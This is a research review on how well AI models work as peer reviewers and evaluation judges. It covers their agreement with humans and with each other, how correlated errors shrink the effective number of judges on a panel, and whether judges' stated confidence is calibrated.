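Leysen and colleagues tested six AI reviewers and found that the correlation between two reviewers' rankings of papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, depending on the pair. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49. So a typical pair of models probably agrees more than a typical pair of people, but some pairs of models agree less.

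AI agents' written reviews also resemble each other more than people's do. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a vector that represents its content and style, and measured how close the vectors were. The average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for the agents and 0.81 for people. The gap widened when they compared only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't fully explain it.

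Models hardly agree on how many papers deserve acceptance. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 7% of the 150 ICLR 2027 papers "weak accept" or higher, while Jev rated 99% that high. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found a similar spread with 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other journals had already published. Individual models recommended major revision or rejection for between 17.5% and 100% of the articles. Differences in harshness make up a much smaller part of the disagreement among human reviewers.

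*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for AI committees. It imitated the NeurIPS experiments, using OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash as separate committees. Each model compared papers two at a time, using the full text and an AI-written review of each. A rating system like those used for chess players converted up to 20,000 comparisons into a ranking, and the top quarter of papers counted as accepted. Many pairs of models disagreed on fewer papers than the human committees, which had disagreed on about a quarter. Models from the same developer agreed most. Some pairs from different developers disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the share expected if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random.

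This is weaker support for AI committees than the headline comparison suggests. Every model had to accept exactly a quarter of the papers, which hides differences in leniency, the most obvious way models disagree. The second NeurIPS committee consisted of different people, so its closest equivalent is a model from a different developer. Rerunning the same model, or using a closely related model, is more like asking the first committee again.

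### Models and people

In the ICLR 2026 study, AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. Noise in the human scores can't easily explain this difference. If people and agents measured the same thing, with a reliability of 0.3 for a single person and 0.49 for a single agent, their scores would correlate at √(0.3 × 0.49) = 0.38. With 60 papers, 0.15 is about two standard errors below that, and the gap is larger if the human scores were averages of several reviewers. The agents apparently agreed partly because of something that people did not see in the papers, which affects how many independent opinions a panel contains.

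Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predict acceptance decisions. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores came from reviews that people had submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector classed about a fifth of these reviews as written by AI. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, human scores had an AUC of 0.822 and AI scores had an AUC of 0.710.

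Some of this gap probably comes from the number of reviews. Papers had about four reviews each, so if the AI-written ones were spread evenly, a paper in this comparison would have had about 1.4 AI reviews and 2.5 human ones. With a single-review reliability of 0.3, averaging 1.4 reviews instead of 2.5 would by itself lower an AUC of 0.822 to roughly 0.77, which would leave about half of the gap. The area chairs had also read these reviews before deciding, so the AUC partly measures which reviews they trusted.

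Models that reviewed papers from scratch showed a similar gap. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matching topics, split equally among talks, posters and rejections. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated talks higher than posters, whereas human reviewers did. The paper's test statistics fit a comparison of 100 accepted with 50 rejected papers, not the reported 200 and 100. If those smaller counts are right, the AUC was 0.92 for the average human rating, 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Opus 4.6 and 0.69 for Gemini. The human figure again has an advantage, because it averages several reviewers and their opinions influenced the decision.

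A fairer test compares a model with one human reviewer, and on this test the best models agree with human reviewers about as much as the reviewers agree with each other. For ICLR papers, Żurawicki and colleagues found an alpha of 0.36 between GPT-5 and the human reviewers, compared with 0.34 among the human reviewers alone. For NeurIPS papers, the figures were 0.26 and 0.24. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest of the five models, reached only 0.14 for ICLR and 0.12 for NeurIPS.

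Guo ran the cleanest version of this test. He tested whether the model's percentile or a third human reviewer's rating better predicted the average rating that two other human reviewers gave each paper.

| Model | Papers | Correlation of the model with two reviewers | Correlation of the third reviewer with the same two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
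| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The samples are small, and the 95% interval for each difference barely includes zero. Still, all three models did at least as well as a human reviewer, and probably better.

Human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at 0.20. In the score model, that implies a reliability of about 0.15 for a single review, half the value at NeurIPS 2021. The coarse rating scale partly explains this, since 57.5% of all ratings were a 2. With reviewers this noisy, even a judge that captured everything they have in common would correlate with the average of two of them at only about 0.51, so a correlation of 0.44 is high.

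Two things could make models seem to agree with human reviewers more than they do. Some of the "human" reviews are partly AI-written, so a model may be agreeing with another model. Models may also remember papers whose decisions are already public. Given the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27, all correctly. Opus 4.6 wrote in 11 of its reviews that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that the authors had withdrawn. Its acceptance rates on similar papers would have predicted about five acceptances. Guo's comparison with human reviewers avoids the memory problem because ICLR will not announce decisions on the papers it used until December 16, 2026.

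### Models use less of the scale

Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers gave those ratings in 60 of 72 reviews of the same papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report that their three models never used either end of a scale from 0 to 10, while human reviewers used the full scale.

A model whose ratings fall in a narrow range may still be able to tell better papers from worse ones. On ICLR 2026 papers, ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted papers from rejected ones no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Percentiles from the same models reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72.

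Even with percentiles, the GPT models did not distinguish exceptional work from ordinary submissions. Guo had the models review papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. Each GPT model's median percentile for these papers was within one point of its median for ordinary submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a low rating (1 or 2) to 16 of 20 award papers, GPT-6 Astra to 18 of 20, Claude Opus 5.5 to 7 of 12 and Gemini 4 Argon to 6 of 16. All four models reviewed 12 of the award papers, and all four gave 6 of those a low rating. If the models had given low ratings independently at these rates, they would have agreed on a low rating for about two. An editor who treated agreement among four models from three developers as strong evidence would have rejected half of these 12 papers.

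### Agreement depends on the task

Models agree much more closely when they have something definite to check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, such as a flipped sign, a misquoted result or percentages that add up to more than 100. They then had twelve AI systems review the papers. They marked the reviews with two panels of three models, each with one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google.

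The first panel had a list of the planted errors and decided whether each review had found them. Its members' verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, and all three agreed in 93.5% of cases. The second panel read complaints that the AI reviewers had made about clean copies of the papers and decided whether each described a real problem. Its members' verdicts had correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, close to models' agreement on scores for whole papers.

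Both panels used the same Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the difference in agreement comes mostly from the question they were asked. Checking a review against a list is close to looking something up, but deciding whether an unclear definition is a real flaw or a quibble requires a standard, and nobody had given the models one. Agreement coefficients also tend to be lower when one verdict is rare, and only about 3% of these complaints from the leading systems turned out to be false.

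When similar models had to find the errors themselves, their results differed widely. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt that explained what to check raised Gemini to 37.3% and Opus to 53.3%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's result. Detailed instructions can thus narrow the gap between models by improving the weaker ones. CAISI's rubric probably has a similar effect, and it also turns part of the job into matching answers against it.

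The audit also shows that a model can learn to give the scores that reviewers give without being able to find the faults that should justify them. OpenReviewer, a small model that its developers trained on tens of thousands of conference reviews, had an alpha of 0.32 with human reviewers in the PRAIB study, almost the same as the alpha among the humans. In the audit, it found 1.1% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 1.7% in machine learning papers.

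### Useful reviews and dependable scores

Some of the strongest claims for AI reviewers concern the text of their reviews. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts for detailed comments. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 judged which review of each draft was better. The AI reviews won on every criterion and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors also compared some of the pairs, without knowing which review was which. They preferred the AI review in the large majority of cases.

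The obvious objection is that an AI model picked most of the winners. To address this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different developer than their reviewer, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style alone was winning, and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) is not persuaded, because models from different developers still reason in similar ways, and because editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't tell how deep a review goes.

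A related task provides some support for this worry. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared literature surveys in their own fields and preferred the AI-written survey in only 23% of the decisive comparisons with a human-written one. When ordinary AI judges ranked the surveys' authors, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.467 with the researchers' rankings. The correlation rose to about 0.78 after the team calibrated a judge on the researchers' choices.

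Other evidence comes from people's ratings of AI reviews. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists rate every comment in reviews of papers in their field. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The largest deployment so far was at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added an AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent out for full review. According to Baumann and colleagues, people surveyed afterwards preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered, but thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors. Li adds that authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, whereas most journals would require this, and cites another study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity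 and politeness.

So AI reviews are often useful, even if the claim that they beat human reviews on every criterion rests largely on AI judges. But we can't infer much about AI scores from that. A review is useful if it contains a few correct points that the authors had missed, because they can ignore the rest. A score is harder to get right, because it must place a paper correctly relative to thousands of others that different judges may have scored. King and Worthington's result doesn't address this, since the service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard.

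AI reviewers' scores also change in response to things unrelated to the research. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers for style, the scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement in which authors disclose their use of AI. When it said that AI had done all the work, all six AI reviewers lowered their average ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale.

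AI judges can make the same correct criticism of a paper and still score it differently. Four models pointed out the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of a paper that won an award at ICML 2026, but they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

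## How many independent opinions does a panel of AI judges contain?

Adding judges to a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. Two studies from 2026 measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. One found that nine models were worth about two independent judges, and the other found that eight models were worth two to three human reviewers. Both studies used human opinion as the answer key, so some shared mistakes may be cases where the models were right and the people were wrong.

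### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about juries. Suppose each judge chooses between two verdicts, all judges have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority vote is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right 68% of the time, a majority of three is right 76% of the time and a majority of nine is right 87% of the time.

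Two judges are independent if, for an item whose correct verdict you know, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't change how likely the other is to have got it wrong too. Models that never see each other's answers can still fail this condition, for instance because they learned from the same text.

Without independence, the theorem guarantees nothing. Three judges who always agree are no better than one, and David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996 that three can even be worse than one. Suppose each judge is still right 68% of the time, but whenever anyone errs, exactly two of the three do. The majority is then right only 52% of the time.

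### The effective number of judges

For scores, a short derivation shows how much correlated errors cost. Suppose *k* judges score an item, each judge's error has variance *v*, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *c*. The variance of the average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

variance of the average error = (*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*cv*) / *k*² = *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*

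If *n* judges had independent errors, the variance of their average error would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

With no correlation, the effective number is *k*, and with perfect correlation it is 1. For correlations in between, it rises as the panel grows but never exceeds 1/*c*. When some pairs of judges are more strongly correlated than others, *c* is the average correlation over all pairs.

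| Judges | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

This formula looks like the Spearman-Brown formula but uses a different correlation. Here *c* is the correlation between the judges' errors, so a lower value is better, and measuring it requires an answer key. Spearman-Brown uses the correlation between the judges' scores, and a higher value is better because the formula treats everything they share as signal.

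### A panel that agrees more can be worse

Suppose paper quality has variance 1, and the errors of human reviewers and AI judges each have variance 2. The human reviewers' errors are independent, but AI judges share 0.8 of their error variance with each other, and the remaining 1.2 is individual. The errors of any two AI judges therefore have a correlation of 0.8 / 2 = 0.4.

One AI judge is as good as one reviewer, since the scores of each correlate with quality at 1/√3 = 0.58. But two AI judges' scores correlate with each other at 1.8 / 3 = 0.60, while two reviewers' scores correlate at 1 / 3 = 0.33.

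Averaging the scores of eight AI judges reduces only the individual part of the error, leaving a variance of 0.8 + 1.2 / 8 = 0.95. An average of *n* reviewers has an error variance of 2/*n*, so the eight AI judges are together as accurate as 2 / 0.95 ≈ 2.1 reviewers.

| Judges | Worth of the AI panel in human reviewers | AI panel's correlation with quality | Human panel's correlation with quality |
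|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the eight AI judges has a reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for eight human reviewers. The AI panel is more reliable because its members make the same errors, so someone who had only the scores would choose the wrong panel.

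In this example, a ninth AI judge would raise the panel's worth only from 2.11 to 2.14 reviewers. Adding a human reviewer instead would raise it to 2.6 with equal weights, and to 3.1 with the best possible weights.

### Nine models, two votes

Kohli measured the error correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label served as the answer key. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three main datasets and added 1,000 from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

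| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the average model was right 67.5% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right at least 75% of the time, which is better than the nine judges did together. The effective number of independent judges was 1.96 for the first five, and the other four added only 0.22. More sophisticated rules for combining the judgments hardly helped.

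The panel beat its average member by 4.5 points on MNLI, so a panel is still useful if nobody knows which judge is best. On the other three datasets, the best single judge clearly beat the majority vote, but identifying that judge requires an answer key.

Even unanimous labels were wrong far more often than independent errors would predict. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the shared error came from labeling items as contradictions when people had not. This mistake accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the 51 items that every model got wrong, although true contradictions made up only 16.5% of the dataset.

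Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random barely changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the effective number to 1.9 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. All nine models received the same instructions in each test, so the results don't show whether giving each judge a different prompt would help.

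An effective number of about two is a bigger loss for a panel of nine than for a panel of three. If the errors of CAISI's three models had a correlation of 0.39, the panel would be equivalent to 1.7 independent judges. It would lose less than half its size, whereas Kohli's panel lost three quarters. No one has published the error correlation for a panel that looks for cheating. A detailed rubric could lower the correlation by removing misunderstandings, or raise it if every judge repeats the rubric's mistakes.

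### Eight models reviewing papers

Reviewing research is very different from labelling sentence pairs. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of up to eight AI models, each from a different family, on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the eight models were Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

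Each model agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 agreed with them most. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers. The models reviewed the papers separately to produce these results, and their shared errors persisted when they then discussed the papers.

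We can use the formula to check whether these results fit together. If one model is equivalent to one reviewer and reviewers' errors are independent, then a panel of eight models is equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 reviewers when the models' errors correlate at 0.24 to 0.33. If the reviewers' own errors correlate at 0.1, the models' errors must correlate at 0.31 to 0.40 to give the same result. That is three to four times the reviewers' correlation, which is within the range that Wei and colleagues report. These model correlations are also close to Kohli's, even though the task was very different and the models were newer.

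The eight models also missed many of the same weaknesses. Their pooled reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. If the models had missed weaknesses independently and at equal rates, each would have had to miss about nine out of ten for all eight to miss that many. More likely, each model misses fewer than that, but they tend to miss the same ones. In its study of individual review comments, the Carnegie Mellon team also found that AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than human reviewers did, and that three AI reviewers together covered only about half of the human reviewers' specific criticisms.

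But missing a third or more of the human criticisms is not necessarily a poor result, because human reviewers also miss most of each other's criticisms. In Gusev's data, two reviews of the same ICLR paper shared only 12% to 21% of the problems on the shorter of their two lists. The studies matched criticisms in different ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but eight models may well have covered more of a reviewer's points than another human reviewer would. The scoring result is stronger evidence against AI panels because it compares them directly with panels of people.

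### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to expect models to share errors: overlapping training data, similar biases from the later training that shapes models' behaviour, and prompts that steer every model towards the same answer. The first two might differ between developers, so an obvious remedy is to choose models from several companies.

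In practice, choosing judges from different model families helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's study, the three pairs of judges with the highest error correlations each combined two families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent opinions fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

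*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

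More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. Sharing a developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy.

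Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A tester who picked these models for diversity would have gained almost none.

The overlap also matters when the judge and the system it grades make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

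Even when mixing families does lower the correlation, the practical benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether factual claims are true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *c*, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

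The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, both models will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models from five families. They used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29%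 across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, but knowing who developed the models is a poor guide to which pairs will accept the same false claims.

### Are some items just hard?

Even if judges share no particular bias, their errors will correlate when some items are harder than others, because all the judges do worse on the hard ones. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that differences in difficulty account for most of the overlap. Across 27,842 items, the median chance-corrected agreement between models was 0.498. After a statistical adjustment for each item's difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. In a later test of ten models, a small correlation of about 0.07 remained between families.

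Kohli reached almost the opposite conclusion after sorting items into three levels of difficulty. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy on MNLI and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With ten levels, they explained 13.5% on MNLI and at most about a third on any dataset. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges was only 2.7.

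The two studies define difficulty differently, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item. Zinner used an item-response model, which infers an item's difficulty from how test-takers, in this case language models, perform on it. If most language models share a misconception about an item, the item-response model will rate the item as difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will then remove that shared error. So the language models seem to struggle with the same items, but often not the ones that people find hard.

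A shared error hurts the panel's accuracy equally whether it comes from a hard item or from similar training, but the best remedy depends on the cause. Adding a person to the panel could help a lot if the items are hard only for language models, but human judges will also struggle with items that are hard for everyone.

### What if the models are right?

Calling something an error assumes the answer key is correct. In Wei and colleagues' study, the key is the recorded opinion of human reviewers, and human reviewers miss many flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which researchers inserted flaws into manuscripts. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight flaws, and 16% found none. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. In the third, 68% of 203 reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

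When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the jury theorem works in reverse, and a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. If each reviewer has a 68% chance of missing a flaw and they err independently, a majority of three will miss it 76% of the time. If models are compared with that majority, a panel that unanimously caught the flaw and marked the paper down would appear to share an error.

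This problem could be large enough to change how we interpret the main result. In the worked example, reviewers' scores have a common part with variance 1 and individual error with variance 2. Suppose that quality accounts for only 0.6 of the common variance, and that a taste reviewers share, such as a liking for difficult mathematics, accounts for the other 0.4. A panel of models whose average score matched quality exactly would correlate with the reviewers' common view at √0.6 = 0.77. An average of three reviewers would have the same correlation. Judged by agreement with other reviewers, a perfect panel would therefore appear equivalent to three human reviewers, which is about what Wei and colleagues found for their panel.

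The example shows that the figure of 2.4 to 3.0 measures how well models predict human opinion, which depends only partly on quality. The measure of missed weaknesses has a similar limitation because, as Newsroom America notes, it gives no credit for problems that only the models raised. Many of those problems are probably real, since the scientists in the Carnegie Mellon study judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' points correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated.

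Mistakes in an answer key can also exaggerate how alike the best models are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, those questions make up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but over a third of those of a model that scores 92%. This could explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors.

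Random noise in the key can also make models' errors look more correlated than they are. Besides analyzing the leaderboards, Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. But when the human rating is too high, every model's rating will seem too low. If each item had one human rating, and the errors of people and models were equally large and completely independent, the models' apparent errors would still correlate at 0.5. Kohli's key has much less of this problem because it combines the labels of 100 people.

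The best evidence that models really share errors comes from tasks where correctness does not depend on human taste. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, Kohli's effective number was 2.0, lower than on the datasets labelled by majority opinion. Most of the leaderboard questions also have a definite answer.

However, the overlap is less of a problem for some tasks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. So the other systems caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is good evidence for using several models to search for mistakes, although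 pooling their findings also pools their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

### How independent are people?

The worked example assumed that human reviewers' errors are independent of one another, which is too generous. Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels available for each item and estimated that the effective number of independent opinions was 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. These values imply error correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 among people, so the models' errors were two to five times as correlated. Wei and colleagues report a similar ratio for reviewers.

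Both comparisons favour people, because people also supplied the answer key. If most of the 100 annotators made the same mistake, it became the correct answer, and models that avoided it were marked wrong. Kohli's method also treats annotators as interchangeable. It uses ten random labels from a pool of 100, so it can't show whether particular people, such as those with the same training, tend to make the same mistakes, as reviewers from one school of thought might.

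Reviewers' own use of AI may bias the comparison the other way. Some reviewers were already consulting models by 2025, the last year in Wei and colleagues' data. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, warns that this makes reviewers' errors correlated. If that happened here, the difference between unaided people and models is larger than Wei and colleagues found.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

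Agreement between models doesn't by itself reveal a shared error, but contradictions in their answers sometimes do. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for their rate of shared error.

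For example, suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The check then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. It misses the other 4 pairs because at least one model rejects the true claim, which makes its answers wrong but consistent.

After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It works worst on the most consistent judges, because a judge that never contradicts itself can still be wrong.

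The same idea applies to judges that compare two answers. If two judges both prefer whichever answer comes first, even after a tester swaps the order, they share an error in one of the two orders. But swapping the order won't reveal a shared preference for the longer answer, because both judges will pick the same answer each time.

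## Can a judge's stated confidence be trusted?

Judges can report how sure they are of a verdict, as NeurIPS reviewers and CAISI's models do. If these ratings are informative, a panel can give more weight to its most confident members or pass uncertain items to someone else. Human reviewers' ratings are somewhat informative, since confident reviewers agree with each other more. AI judges tend to be overconfident, and their stated confidence is often a poor guide to which of their verdicts are wrong. Disagreement within a panel is a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong, but judges can also agree on a wrong verdict.

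### Calibrated is not the same as informative

*Confidence calibration* is the match between how sure a judge says it is and how often it is right. If a judge is 80% sure of each of 100 verdicts, about 80 of them should be right. (Conference organisers also use "calibration" for correcting harsh and lenient reviewers, which is a different problem.)

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence in a verdict and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is calculated from groups of verdicts with similar confidence. It is the average gap between a group's average confidence and its share of right verdicts, weighted by group size. Lower is better for both.

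Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. It is 90% sure of six, of which four are right, and 60% sure of the other four, of which two are right.

ECE = 0.6 × |0.67 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.18

Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.27

The AUC measures directly how well the judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which neither of the other two numbers does. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares this judge with two others that are also right six times out of ten.

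| Confidence in ten verdicts, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on six (four right), 60% on four (two right) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% on every right verdict, 85% on every wrong one | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The judge that is always 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which verdicts to check. The judge in the bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet rechecking its verdicts below 90% confidence would catch every mistake. A tester with an answer key could also fix its calibration by reading 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong". No such conversion would help with the first judge, because it gives every verdict the same confidence.

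### What reviewers' ratings measure

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for peer reviewers' confidence ratings, because the ratings aren't probabilities and there is no answer key. The rating scale can also mix certainty with knowledge of the literature. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, describe a common version on which 1 is an educated guess and 5 means that the reviewer is absolutely certain and knows the literature very well. A reviewer who knows the literature but is unsure about the paper has no obvious number to choose.

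Wu and colleagues compared reviewers' confidence ratings with the text of about 34,000 reviews, mostly from ICLR. More confident reviewers wrote longer reviews, averaging 511 words at confidence 5 and 239 at confidence 1. Of the topics the study tracked, comparison with earlier work correlated most strongly with confidence, though only at 0.13. Both results suggest that the ratings partly reflect familiarity with the subject.

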